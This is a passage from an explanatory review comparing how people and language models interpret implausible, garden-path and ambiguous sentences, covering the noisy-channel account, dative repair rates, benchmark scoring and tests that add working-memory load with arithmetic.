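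ChatGPT made almost no mistakes on plausible sentences, so it wasn't guessing often, but it may still have leaned towards "yes". In the candle item, "yes" is the literal answer after a plausible sentence and the repaired answer after an implausible one. If the other questions work the same way, a model that always answered "yes" would give nonliteral answers to 0% of plausible sentences and 100% of implausible ones. So would a model that ignored the grammar and answered from what mothers, daughters and candles usually do. ChatGPT's answers to DO sentences come close to this pattern. The best evidence that the grammar affected its answers is that it read 44% of the PO sentences literally.

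A constant bias towards answering "yes" would raise both repair rates, but it couldn't create the gap between them, because the question is the same for both constructions. It would narrow the gap, since some answers would be "yes" regardless of the sentence.

Another experiment in the paper also suggests that ChatGPT does not simply answer "yes" regardless of the question. After sentences such as "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", ChatGPT answered "yes" to only 9% of questions asking whether the poacher had the rifle, and to 97% of those asking whether the hunter used it. The figures for Vicuna were 72% and 97%. Vicuna strongly favoured "yes" here but wrongly answered "no" to many of the plausible "gave" sentences (again assuming that the other questions follow the candle item), so its bias evidently changed with the task.

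### How much likelier is a dropped "to"?

The noisy-channel rule from the first section gives another way to compare the gaps. A repair rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3. These odds combine how much more likely the plausible meaning is with how likely the error is. Suppose the plausible meaning has the same advantage in both constructions, and the two constructions are equally common. Dividing one set of odds by the other then cancels that advantage and leaves how much more likely a reader thinks a dropped "to" is than an added one.

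For people, the ratio of the two odds is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. ChatGPT's 92% corresponds to odds of 11.5 to 1 and its 56% to about 1.3 to 1, which gives a ratio of about 9. By this measure, the difference between the two errors is about six times as large in ChatGPT's answers as in people's. Either a strong expectation of plausible meanings or a general readiness to assume mistakes would raise the repair rates in both constructions, so the two percentages can't show why ChatGPT's are so high.

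The human ratio of 1.5 probably understates how sharply an individual reader distinguishes the errors. Suppose two readers both consider a dropped "to" nine times as likely as an added one. The first readily assumes errors and repairs 90% of DO sentences and 50% of PO sentences. The second rarely does and repairs 10% and about 1%. Their averages are 50% and 26%, and the ratio calculated from those averages is about 3. Human readers vary in how often they repair, while all of ChatGPT's runs came from a single model. Part of the difference between 1.5 and 9 may therefore come from comparing the average of a varied group with one model. Finding out how much would require the individual human answers.

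### What the statistics can say about Vicuna

Cai and colleagues conclude that Vicuna, unlike ChatGPT, was not sensitive to the difference between the two constructions, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Vicuna repaired 54% of implausible DO sentences and 47% of implausible PO sentences. This gap was in the same direction as the human one but was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and its size did not differ significantly from the human gap either (p = 0.74). Vicuna may therefore lack the human pattern, or it may have roughly the same pattern, obscured by many wrong answers.

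This uncertainty must come mostly from differences between the sentences, since there were only 20 items, each run a thousand times. If Cai and colleagues divided the runs evenly, Vicuna answered about 5,000 times in each of the four versions. With that many answers, a seven-point gap between two versions would be far larger than chance would produce if every sentence behaved alike.

The large number of runs also affects the direct comparison between ChatGPT and people. When Cai and colleagues pooled the two, the repair rates were 90% for implausible DO sentences and 55% for PO sentences, almost exactly ChatGPT's own, evidently because its answers far outnumbered the human ones. The pooled averages therefore reveal little about people. A separate test comparing the DO–PO gap in ChatGPT and people is more useful, and it showed a clear difference (p < 0.001).

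### Taking out the published examples

To check for contamination, Cai and colleagues removed two items used as examples in the literature (the candle item and one about a girl tossing an apple to a boy) and analysed the remaining 18.

ChatGPT's results barely changed. It repaired 92% of the remaining implausible DO sentences and 57% of the PO ones. Vicuna's rates fell slightly, to 52% and 46%. Its gap between DO and PO sentences was significantly larger for implausible sentences than for plausible ones in the full set (p = 0.043), but not without the examples (p = 0.060). This change is too small to mean much, but it shows that Vicuna's result was weak to begin with.

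The check makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had memorised the answers to a couple of famous sentences, but it can't rule out that the model had learned the general pattern. Papers about this experiment state that readers repair a missing "to" more often than an extra one, and a model could apply that to sentences it had never seen. The full list of items may also have been in the training data. According to the preprint, it is improbable that the models behaved like people solely because they had learned the effects from research papers. That seems reasonable for an effect this large, although the experiment included no new sentences to confirm it.

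Cai and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation of the repairs. Transformer models, the type behind both chatbots, represent each word differently depending on the words around it, which might lead them to fit an odd sentence to its likely meaning. This could explain why a model repairs implausible sentences at all, but not why ChatGPT repairs the DO sentences more often. The preprint leaves that question to further research.

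### The same test on 20 models

In *HLB*, Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) turned ten of the 12 experiments, including the dative test, into a benchmark of how closely models resemble people. They report results for 20 models, although their results table has 21 rows. They also collected new data from 2,205 people and kept 1,905 native English speakers from the UK and the US after checks for attention and effort.

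Each person saw only one trial from each experiment, and so read a single "gave" sentence in the whole session. This kept participants from getting used to implausible sentences, which matters because people repair less after reading many of them. Each prompt to the models also contained the instructions and just one sentence, and the models gave 100 answers per item at their default settings. The conditions for people and models were therefore more similar than in the earlier study.

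Duan and colleagues didn't ask whether a model shows the same effect as people. They measured how far the distribution of its answers to each item differs from the human distribution. If P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, the score for an item is:

score = 1 − ½ [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)]

The part after the minus sign is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. To calculate KL(P‖M), we multiply each possible answer's probability in P by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in P to its probability in M, then add up the results. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 when people and the model answer in the same proportions and 0 when they have no answers in common. The benchmark averages the scores of all items in an experiment.

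For an invented item that people repair 60% of the time and a model repairs 95% of the time, the calculation goes as follows:

- The average distribution M has 77.5% repairs and 22.5% literal answers.
- KL(P‖M) = 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.775) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.225) ≈ 0.110.
- KL(Q‖M) = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.775) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.225) ≈ 0.171.
- Half the sum of the two is about 0.14, so the score is 0.86.

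A score of 0.86 sounds close to human, although the model almost always repairs a sentence that four people in ten read literally.

### The scores for implausible sentences

The headings in the benchmark's results table don't match the order of the experiments. The list of experiments and the appendix both put the two syntax tests before the two meaning tests, which makes the dative test number seven. The results table numbers its columns from one to ten, but it has "Meaning" above columns five and six and "Syntax" above columns seven and eight. Since the list and the appendix agree, the scores below, which are out of 100, come from column seven.

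| Family | Scores on the dative test |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 7B: 50; 13B: 74 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 8B: 59; 70B: 57 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | 8B: 79; 70B: 80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo: 71; GPT-4o-mini: 46; GPT-4o: 47 |
| Mistral, 7B | version 0.1: 69; version 0.2: 46; version 0.3: 49 |
| Mistral, other | 8x7B: 43; Nemo: 52 |
| Other models | Phi-3-mini: 76; Command R+: 66; StarChat2: 62; Yi-1.5-34B: 61; CodeLlama-34B: 58; Zephyr-7B alpha: 44; Zephyr-7B beta: 38 |

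Neither size nor general ability predicts these scores well. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 score almost the same, as do the two sizes of Llama 3. Scores rose by at least 20 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but fell by about as much from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and from the first to the third version of Mistral's 7B model. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same average across all ten experiments, at 58.3 and 58.6, despite the large gap between them on this test.

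The group headings may still be right and the column numbers wrong. The dative scores would then be in column five, where they range from 67 to 89. The main comparisons would be the same, because in both columns the Llama 3.1 models score higher than GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models of the same size, GPT-3.5-turbo scores higher than GPT-4o, and the first version of Mistral's 7B model scores higher than the third.

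The numbers in column seven have another problem. If people repair an item 60% of the time, a model that answers only "yes" or "no" can't score below about 60, which is the score for never repairing it. Yet 12 of the 21 rows are below 60. Scores this low are possible only if people were nearly unanimous on many items where the models disagreed with them, or if the calculation counted more than two kinds of answer.

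The benchmark's word-association test has the same problem more obviously. Duan and colleagues report that, after reading a sentence that used "post" to mean a job, 20% of people gave a job-related association for the word, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-70B. If the calculation counted only job-related and other associations, and every item matched this average, the score would be about 92, but the table gives 6. So the calculation must have used finer categories in at least some of the experiments, perhaps the individual words that people and models gave. It is safest to treat the dative scores as a rough ranking, and we can't calculate a model's repair rate from them.

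### What the score leaves out

Even when calculated correctly, the score doesn't show whether a model repairs sentences more or less often than people do. In the invented example, where people repaired 60% of the time, a model that repaired 95% of the time scored 0.86. A model that repaired 18% of the time would get the same score, although the first model repairs far too much and the second reads far too literally. Duan and colleagues don't print repair rates for this test, so readers can't tell which kind of error a low-scoring model makes.

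The score also barely reflects the difference between dropped and added words, which the dative experiment is meant to test. Suppose we apply the formula to average repair rates, and people repair 50% of implausible DO sentences and 40% of PO sentences. A model that repairs 40% and 50% contradicts the noisy-channel prediction, but it scores about 0.99 because each rate is only ten points from the human one. ChatGPT repairs more DO than PO sentences, as people do, but its rates of 92% and 56% give it a lower score of about 0.91. Vicuna, with 54% and 47%, scores more than 0.99.

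Cai and colleagues' test therefore favours ChatGPT and the benchmark's formula favours Vicuna on the same answers to implausible sentences, because the two methods measure different things. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's answers depend on the kind of error needs separate DO and PO rates. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of a group of human participants also needs those rates to be close to the human ones, and should check the plausible sentences too, where Vicuna's many mistakes would lower its score.

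### Newer models

No rerun of the dative test on models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. Duan set up a leaderboard for this kind of evaluation on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, but the site lists it as "sleeping", meaning it isn't running.

The nearest substitute is the study by Emura and Sugawara, which tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini. They used different and much longer sentences, which combined an implausible clause such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift" with two other clauses. Before analysing the effect of added arithmetic, they dropped any construction for which a model answered fewer than 80% of the questions correctly without the arithmetic. They applied this limit separately to plausible and implausible sentences.

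The PO sentences passed for those four models and for Llama-3.3, so all five gave the wrong answer to at most a fifth of the questions about implausible PO sentences. The ChatGPT of December 2022 gave the nonliteral answer to 56% of its own set. This suggests that some later models read such sentences more literally than both the old ChatGPT and the people in the 2013 study, who repaired about 40%. But Emura and Sugawara chose their models and prompts partly by requiring at least 70% accuracy on implausible sentences, so models that often repair sentences were unlikely to be included. GPT-3.5-turbo did not meet their entry requirements, which also included an arithmetic test.

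The DO sentences failed the 80% limit for all seven models and for the 14 people whose data Emura and Sugawara kept. If the failures were on the implausible versions, these models still repair DO sentences more often than PO ones, as people do. But Emura and Sugawara don't say whether the failures came from the plausible or the implausible versions, and a model could fail on the implausible ones for reasons other than repair.

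Their results may also explain GPT-4o's low score on the benchmark. A model that reads at least 80% of implausible PO sentences correctly is more likely to differ from people by being too literal than by repairing too much. If GPT-4o is too literal, it differs from human readers in the opposite direction from the ChatGPT of 2022. However, Duan and colleagues used different sentences and a different prompt, so confirming this explanation would require the repair rates behind their scores.

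## Reversed roles: what models know about plausibility and how they use it

Readers have a reason to repair "The laptop bought the teacher" only if they know that teachers buy laptops and laptops don't buy anything. In the noisy-channel rule, this knowledge is part of the prior. A language model needs it too, but may have it without using it to interpret a sentence, so researchers have to test having the knowledge and using it separately.

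### Impossible events and unlikely ones

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) tested the knowledge in five models that are now outdated, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023). None was instruction-tuned. Like the 2024 comparison of probabilities and prompts, the study counted how often a model gave the plausible sentence of a pair the higher probability. It didn't test how the models understood either sentence, so its results concern knowledge rather than repair.

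The main set included 128 mostly impossible reversals of a person and an object ("The laptop bought the teacher") and 129 merely unlikely reversals of two living beings ("The boy tutored the nanny"). A further 395 pairs changed the object instead of reversing the roles, and 38 reversals came from a brain-imaging study. Control pairs and passive versions brought the total to 1,215.

| Implausible version of the pair | People | MPT | RoBERTa | BERT | GPT-J | GPT-2 |
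|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher. | 100% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| The actor won the battle (not "the award"). | 99% | 93% | 91% | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| The criminal is arresting the cop. | 100% | 89% | 79% | 89% | 82% | 84% |
| The boy tutored the nanny. | 95% | 84% | 78% | 77% | 75% | 74% |

The human figures are averages of many ratings per sentence. For the main set, Kauf and colleagues also excluded participants who did not rate the plausible person-and-object sentences at least one point higher than the reversed ones on a seven-point scale. The 100% in the first row is therefore partly a result of how participants were selected.

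A model could do well on the laptop sentences by learning only that "bought" needs a living subject. The actor sentences help to check this because they are unlikely without breaking any such rule. On average, the models scored 96% on the laptop type, 89% on the actor type and 78% on the nanny type. Kauf and colleagues conclude that models are better at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones, whether or not both participants are alive. Larger models did better on the nanny type, but even MPT scored well below people.

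Repair depends on how much more probable the plausible sentence is, which is lost when we only count which sentence gets the higher probability. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people rated the plausible version 0.78 higher on average for person-and-object reversals and 0.38 higher for reversals of two living beings. The models' scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.06. Because the models' scores are logarithms, even a small gap can mean a large ratio between probabilities. If the full range were 50 bits (an invented figure), a gap of 0.19 would make the plausible version about 700 times as likely, and a gap of 0.06 would make it only eight times as likely. A model that followed the noisy-channel rule might then repair person-and-object reversals but would have little reason to repair reversals of two living beings.

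On some pairs, the models preferred the implausible sentence. Only one of the five models gave "The craftsman taught the trainee" a higher probability than "The trainee taught the craftsman", although people found the first clearly more plausible. Of the 19 hardest pairs, 18 involved two living beings. In four of the 19, such as the pair in which an orderly assists a dentist or the reverse, people also rated the supposedly implausible version higher, so some of the models' errors were reasonable.

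### Newer measurements

Later studies suggest that sentence probabilities understate how well models can distinguish plausible sentences from implausible ones. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) asked models directly for plausibility ratings. One of their sets contained 60 pairs such as "The park ranger documented which eagle the hunter had shot" and its reversal, in which the eagle shoots the hunter. When the prompt included similar examples, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, almost as high as the 0.94 correlation between two random halves of the human raters. The other models did much worse on these unusual sentences. GPT-4 was still unreliable at finer distinctions, such as whether two sensible sentences were equally plausible.

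Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *STRIVE*, a system for writing and checking experimental sentences. The system keeps the event fixed and changes only who performs it. A goalie catching a soccer ball with their hands is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. Eight student researchers rated 120 such sentences. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent models in this line of work, agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Even the best model classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly, and people also disagreed most near the boundary between plausible and implausible. These errors probably matter little for repair, because a hockey player catching a soccer ball is hardly strange enough to make a reader suspect a mistake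 in the sentence, and a laptop buying a teacher is far from the boundary.

Sentence probability, however, can mislead even when one event is impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared impossible sentences with possible but unlikely ones. One pair was "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence ending in "traveler". Only a traveller could fund research, but "microscope" is much closer in meaning to "scientific research". When the impossible sentence had the related word and the unlikely one didn't, every model tested performed at or below chance. Role reversals avoid this problem because both versions contain the same words. The problem remains for sentences that a model could repair by replacing a word, since the model may favour a word for its associations even if the event makes no sense.

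The models may nevertheless represent the difference internally. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in the hidden states of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a model computes at each token. The researchers paired sentences from different categories, such as chilling a drink with ice (probable) and with fire (impossible), and subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then classified each new pair by checking which sentence's hidden state lay further along it.

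In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions separated the categories as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. This was also true of the deliberately difficult pairs, including reversals like the laptop sentence and the ones about funding research. The directions also predicted human judgements. Only 5% of people said that someone could be about to "clean a cloud". The predicted figure was 9% using Gemma-2-9B's hidden states and 57% using its sentence probabilities. In smaller models, probability was sometimes the better guide.

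A direction in a hidden state might not affect the model's output. Lepori and colleagues give preliminary evidence that adding these directions changes the generated text, but they didn't test whether the directions affect the model's interpretation of who did what.

### Does plausibility override grammar?

GELP, a dataset that Asami and Sugawara published in 2024, comes closer to that question. It contains eight constructions: active and passive sentences, DO and PO sentences with verbs such as "gave", the corresponding pair for making something for someone ("The cook made the man the bread"), and two with verbs of feeling. The person who has the feeling is named by the first noun in one of these ("The girl liked the book") and by the second noun in the other ("The book pleased the girl").

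For each construction, Asami and Sugawara had GPT-3.5-turbo draft 80 plausible sentences, which they corrected by hand. They then swapped the living and non-living nouns to make 80 implausible sentences. They asked two questions about each sentence, one about the event it describes and one about the reverse. They also made longer versions of the sentences by adding one or two unrelated clauses, such as "the singer broke the window". Across the three lengths, there are 7,680 items.

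The majority answer was correct on 87.9% of plausible items and 85.4% of implausible ones. The gap should have been much larger if readers were letting plausibility override grammar. Length had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 92.8% for one clause to 86.2% for two and 80.9% for three.

This seems to conflict with the 2013 study, in which readers repaired about half of the implausible DO sentences. Part of the difference comes from counting the majority answer of three people. If each reader had a 28% chance of an error, the majority would be wrong only about 19% of the time.

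The questions may also have hidden some repairs. A reader who takes "The boy gave the apple the girl" to mean that the girl got the apple will answer "yes" to "Did the boy give the girl the apple?", which counts as an error. The same reader may well repair the other question, "Did the boy give the apple the girl?", and answer "yes" again, which counts as correct. Repairing that question after the plausible sentence also leads to a "yes", but there it counts as an error, so the wrong "yes" answers after plausible sentences could be repairs of the question.

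A reader who repairs both sentences and questions would therefore make mistakes only when the correct answer is "no". These mistakes would be about equally common after plausible and implausible sentences, and would occur mostly in constructions that are easy to repair. The human results fit this pattern. People were at least 94.5% accurate when the correct answer was "yes". When it was "no", they were 85.6% accurate on passives, which people seldom repair, and 66.0% accurate on the four constructions with three nouns, which take only one edit to repair.

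Asami and Sugawara attribute the mistakes to shallow reading, and think three nouns made it more likely than two did. Their explanation accounts more directly for the effect of length, although a reader who remembers a sentence poorly also has more reason to rely on what usually happens. The 2013 question, "Did the daughter receive something/someone?", avoids the ambiguity because it doesn't repeat the odd wording.

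The models were all versions of BERT, which Asami and Sugawara trained further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Longer sentences lowered the models' accuracy too:

| Reader | One clause | Two clauses | Three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority answer | 92.8% | 86.2% | 80.9% |
| BERT-base | 74.1% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| BERT-large | 77.9% | 77.1% | 75.0% |

The averages look moderately human, but BERT-base's accuracy varied widely by construction. It correctly rejected 83.3% of role reversals in active sentences, 43.5% in passives and only 7.0% in the four constructions with three nouns. It therefore accepted 93% of the reversals in those four constructions. Half of the items began with a plausible sentence and half with an implausible one, so it must have accepted at least 86% of the reversals in each half. BERT-base would thus accept that the boy gave the apple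 to the girl after the sentence that he gave the girl to the apple, and vice versa. It was ignoring the order of the nouns, so there was almost no literal interpretation for plausibility to override. GELP therefore provides no good evidence of repair in BERT. Newer models have been tested on these sentences only alongside a second task, which the next section covers.

### A sound sentence with a misleading beginning

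Garden-path sentences are different because they contain no mistake to repair. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to take "the deer" as what the man hunted. Then they reach "ran", which needs "the deer" as its subject. The grammatical reading leaves open what the man was hunting, but many readers still think it was the deer.

In their February 2025 study, Amouyal and colleagues separated the effects of misleading structure and plausibility. They reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which removes the misleading beginning. They also replaced "deer" with "child", since people rarely hunt children. Another set of sentences used verbs such as "wash", which can mean "wash oneself". In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy is washing himself, so the verb isn't missing an object.

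Native English speakers read the sentences one word at a time, with each word shown for half a second, and then had five seconds to answer a question. They answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly ("Did the deer run into the woods?"), but 37.0% of the critical ones ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). They made more mistakes when the noun was a plausible object, and this increased errors more than the misleading structure did. When the noun was plausible, the difference between the two clause orders was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

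Some of these "mistakes" are sensible. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as the correct answer to the hunting question, while acknowledging that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he may well be hunting that deer. A reader who understands the sentence can still infer this, which would explain why people also said "yes" when the order of the clauses gave them no reason to misread it. The washing sentences are better evidence of misreading, because the correct answer to their question really is "no".

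The models showed the same effects, and stronger models showed them more clearly. The comparison covered OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to o1-preview and several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo. The models were generally more accurate when the noun was an implausible object, whichever clause came first. In every family, larger models also matched people more closely in which items were difficult.

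The best model, o1-preview, however, averaged 78% accuracy, about twice the human figure on the critical questions. Two advantages may explain some of this difference. The models received the whole sentence with the question, and their prompts included other questions with correct answers, which may have taught them to answer "no" to anything the sentence doesn't state. These advantages make it more surprising that o1-preview still gave so many wrong answers to a question about a short sentence.

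### Checking the answers with paraphrases and pictures

The paraphrase test asked models to split each sentence in two. "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods" was correct, and any version with "hunted" and "deer" in the same half was wrong. Amouyal and colleagues left out OLMo and the small Qwen models that couldn't follow the format. The remaining models all made more mistakes on garden-path sentences than on the reordered ones, and they did best on garden-path sentences when the noun was an implausible object. Their answers to the questions showed the same pattern.

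The agreement was weaker for individual sentences. Amouyal and colleagues checked whether a model's probability of answering correctly predicted a correct paraphrase. They calculated the chance that this probability was higher for a randomly chosen sentence the model paraphrased correctly than for one it paraphrased incorrectly. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The models averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.60 to 0.77, which means they passed one test and failed the other on many sentences.

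Almost all the models, for example, paraphrased over 90% of the reordered sentences correctly, whether or not the noun was a plausible object, yet plausibility still affected their answers to the questions. Most likely, the models parsed "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" correctly and then inferred that the man was hunting the deer. If so, some of the plausibility effect in the questions comes from inference rather than misreading, as may also be true for people.

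Amouyal and colleagues also gave the sentences to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and sorted the pictures by hand. Pictures of the wrong event, such as the boy washing the dog, were more common for garden-path sentences and for sentences with plausible objects. The pattern again matches, but pictures are poor evidence for the hunting sentences, because even an artist who understood the text would find it hard to draw a hunter and a fleeing deer without suggesting that the hunter was hunting the deer. DALL-E 3 is also a separate system from o1-preview, so its pictures can't confirm how o1-preview read the sentences. Amouyal and colleagues collected paraphrases and pictures only from models, but an earlier study by Patson and colleagues had found the same misreadings in human paraphrases.

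### When the grammar leaves the choice open

Both readings of an ambiguous sentence are grammatical, so plausibility can favor one without overriding the grammar. Under the noisy-channel rule, the received words fit both meanings without any error, so the prior alone should decide between them.

Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used this kind of sentence in Turkish, where a relative clause comes before the noun it describes. One sentence means "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but fashion models have more reason than bodyguards to flee reporters. Plausibility favours the possessor (here, the fashion model) in this and 19 other sentences, and the main noun ("bodyguard" in this example) in another 20. A separate group of people rated the readings to confirm the difference.

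After removing unusually fast and slow participants, Karakaş had data from 86 native speakers, who read each sentence and answered a question about who was meant. He tested the language models by comparing the average log probability per token of two short continuations, one for each reading. The table gives the percentage of choices for the main noun.

| Reader | Plausibility favours the possessor | Plausibility favours the main noun | Shift |
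|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Turkish version | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (July 2025) | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

People followed plausibility, and none of the models did so reliably. But Qwen3 was tested on only ten sentences of each type, so even a shift about as large as people's, from three in ten to seven in ten, wouldn't have been statistically significant (p = 0.18). The other two models were tested on 20 of each type, where a human-sized shift would probably have shown up. Karakaş also compared how strongly Qwen3 preferred one continuation over the other. That difference was significant, but in the opposite direction to people's (p = 0.027).

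Karakaş suggests that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it reliably while working out the structure of a sentence. His results are compatible with this, but also with the models lacking that knowledge. The plausibility ratings came from people, and he didn't test whether the three models treated a fashion model as more likely than a bodyguard to run away from reporters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model might lack this knowledge. The wording of the continuations could also have favoured one reading. This would hide small shifts in preference, because each sentence counts only as a choice for one noun or the other.

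A control could largely settle whether the language models lack knowledge about plausibility or fail to use it. The researcher would give each language model two unambiguous Turkish sentences, "The model ran away from reporters" and "The bodyguard ran away from reporters", and compare their probabilities or ask which is more plausible. If a language model favoured the first but still attached the clause to the bodyguard, the failure would be in using that knowledge. Karakaş did not test the strongest systems for Turkish, so the experiment would also need to include newer models before anyone could extend the negative finding to them.

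## Cognitive load, noise and the identity of the speaker

How often people repair a sentence depends on the circumstances as well as the sentence. In the 2013 study, people made more repairs when the surrounding sentences contained errors. Difficult grammar, background noise and a foreign accent also make people rely more on plausibility.

### Difficult sentences and older listeners

Ayasse, Hodson and Wingfield (2021), in *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences*, played sentences to 40 adults in their mid-sixties to late eighties and 20 adults aged 18 to 30. Some sentences had an easy structure, as in "The eagle that attacked the rabbit was large", and others had a harder one, as in "The rabbit that the eagle attacked was large", where the first noun isn't the attacker. Swapping the two nouns made each sentence implausible. After each sentence, the listeners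 answered a question about who did what to whom.

Both groups made more mistakes on implausible sentences, especially those with the harder structure. This combination affected the older adults most, and they gave the literal answer only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Hearing loss is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers adjusted the volume for each person and checked that everyone could repeat single words at that level.

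A score of 50% could mean that the older adults repaired half of these sentences or that they guessed. The researchers also measured the listeners' pupils, which widen with mental effort. When younger adults gave the literal answer to a hard implausible sentence, their pupils widened more than when they gave the plausible answer (p = 0.011). This suggests that the plausible interpretation took less effort, as good-enough processing predicts. The older adults showed the same difference on the easy structure (p = 0.028) but not on the hard one (p = 0.305). Ayasse and colleagues suggest that people stop trying harder once they no longer expect it to help, so at least some of the older adults' answers to the hardest sentences may have been guesses.

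### Speech in a noisy café

Background noise has a much larger effect. The German words *Liege* (lounger) and *Liebe* (love) differ by one consonant. In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021) swapped such pairs between recordings, so that 87 German speakers heard sentences such as "At the pool in the hotel there was only one free love left". The listeners then typed the last word they had heard, with the rest of the sentence on the screen.

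The table gives the probability that an average listener reported the word in the recording instead of the similar word that made sense. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model, which excludes all other answers.

| The two words differ in | Quiet | Noise as loud as the word | Noise 5 decibels louder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consonant such as b or g | 90% | 6% | 2% |
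| A vowel | 98% | 24% | 7% |

Noise hides a short burst like "b" more easily than a long, steady vowel, and listeners relied more on context when the sound was harder to hear. *Rational speech comprehension* (Van Os, Kray and Demberg, 2022), a follow-up with 48 younger adults, found that the type of noise matters too. White noise, a steady hiss, caused more errors on sounds such as "f" and "s", while café noise caused more errors on vowels. The noisy-channel rule predicts this, because a listener who can't tell which word produced a sound has to rely on the prior.

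In the 2021 study, listeners who reported the plausible but wrong word rated their confidence at 3.0 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 3.5 for correct answers, so many of them probably didn't know they had corrected anything. This supports Fang's argument in the first section that some apparent inferences about a speaker are really errors of perception, although these listeners were identifying a single word rather than working out who did what.

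A language model that reads text can't mishear a word, so a researcher has to make its task harder in some other way.

### Sums between the words

In April 2026, Emura and Sugawara reported an attempt to do this with arithmetic. They took implausible sentences and their plausible counterparts from the GELP dataset, each with two unrelated clauses attached, and inserted a piece of an addition problem after each word. One item begins "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633", where "x5633" stands for the answer to 5 + 6. Each model answered yes/no questions about the sentences in three conditions:

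- No sums: the model read the sentence alone.
- Sums ignored: the model read the sentence with the sums in it, and the prompt told it to ignore them.
- Sums solved: the model read the same mixture, wrote out the answers to the sums and then answered the question.

The idea comes from a memory test in which people do arithmetic while memorising words. Psychologists think of working memory as holding information while processing something else, and Emura and Sugawara argue that longer sentences alone don't test this. In Asami and Sugawara's earlier experiment, longer sentences lowered accuracy on both plausible and implausible sentences.

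The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three 30-digit numbers. Emura and Sugawara discarded any type of sum that a model got wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, solved only 4% of the hardest ones. They also discarded individual trials with a wrong sum, so that a model couldn't do well by skipping the arithmetic.

### Measuring the extra loss

A model that is solving sums may become less accurate on every kind of sentence, which wouldn't be evidence of repair. Emura and Sugawara therefore measured how much the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew, a method called difference-in-differences. For each condition, they calculated

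Δ = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

and then subtracted one condition's gap from another's:

D = Δ(sums solved) − Δ(sums ignored)

They made the same comparison between solving sums and having no sums. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sums | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| Sums ignored | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
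| Sums solved | 92% | 78% | 14 points |

D is 9 points (14 − 5) compared with ignoring the sums, and 10 points (14 − 4) compared with having none. Accuracy on the plausible sentences also fell by 6 points between the first row and the last, but the subtraction removes this general decline. Emura and Sugawara calculated D for each item and tested whether the median was above zero.

Comparing trials where the model solves the sums with trials where it ignores them is especially useful because the sentence and the numbers are the same in both. If the gap grows only when the model solves the sums, the messy text alone can't be the cause.

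### Two patterns among seven models

The seven models came out between May 2024 and April 2025. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed the pattern Emura and Sugawara were looking for. Solving the sums lowered these models' accuracy on implausible sentences in four of the six constructions they analysed. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which answered nearly all the questions correctly in every condition.

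GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when there were numbers between the words, even when the prompt told them to ignore the numbers. Having to solve the sums made no significant further difference. A noisy-channel reader might behave like this, because stray numbers make a text look unreliable and could raise the reader's estimate of how many errors it contains. This explanation works only if the extra mistakes were repairs.

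### Repair or confusion?

Emura and Sugawara conclude that limited resources push some models, like people, towards plausible interpretations. Lower accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because a confused model also gives wrong answers.

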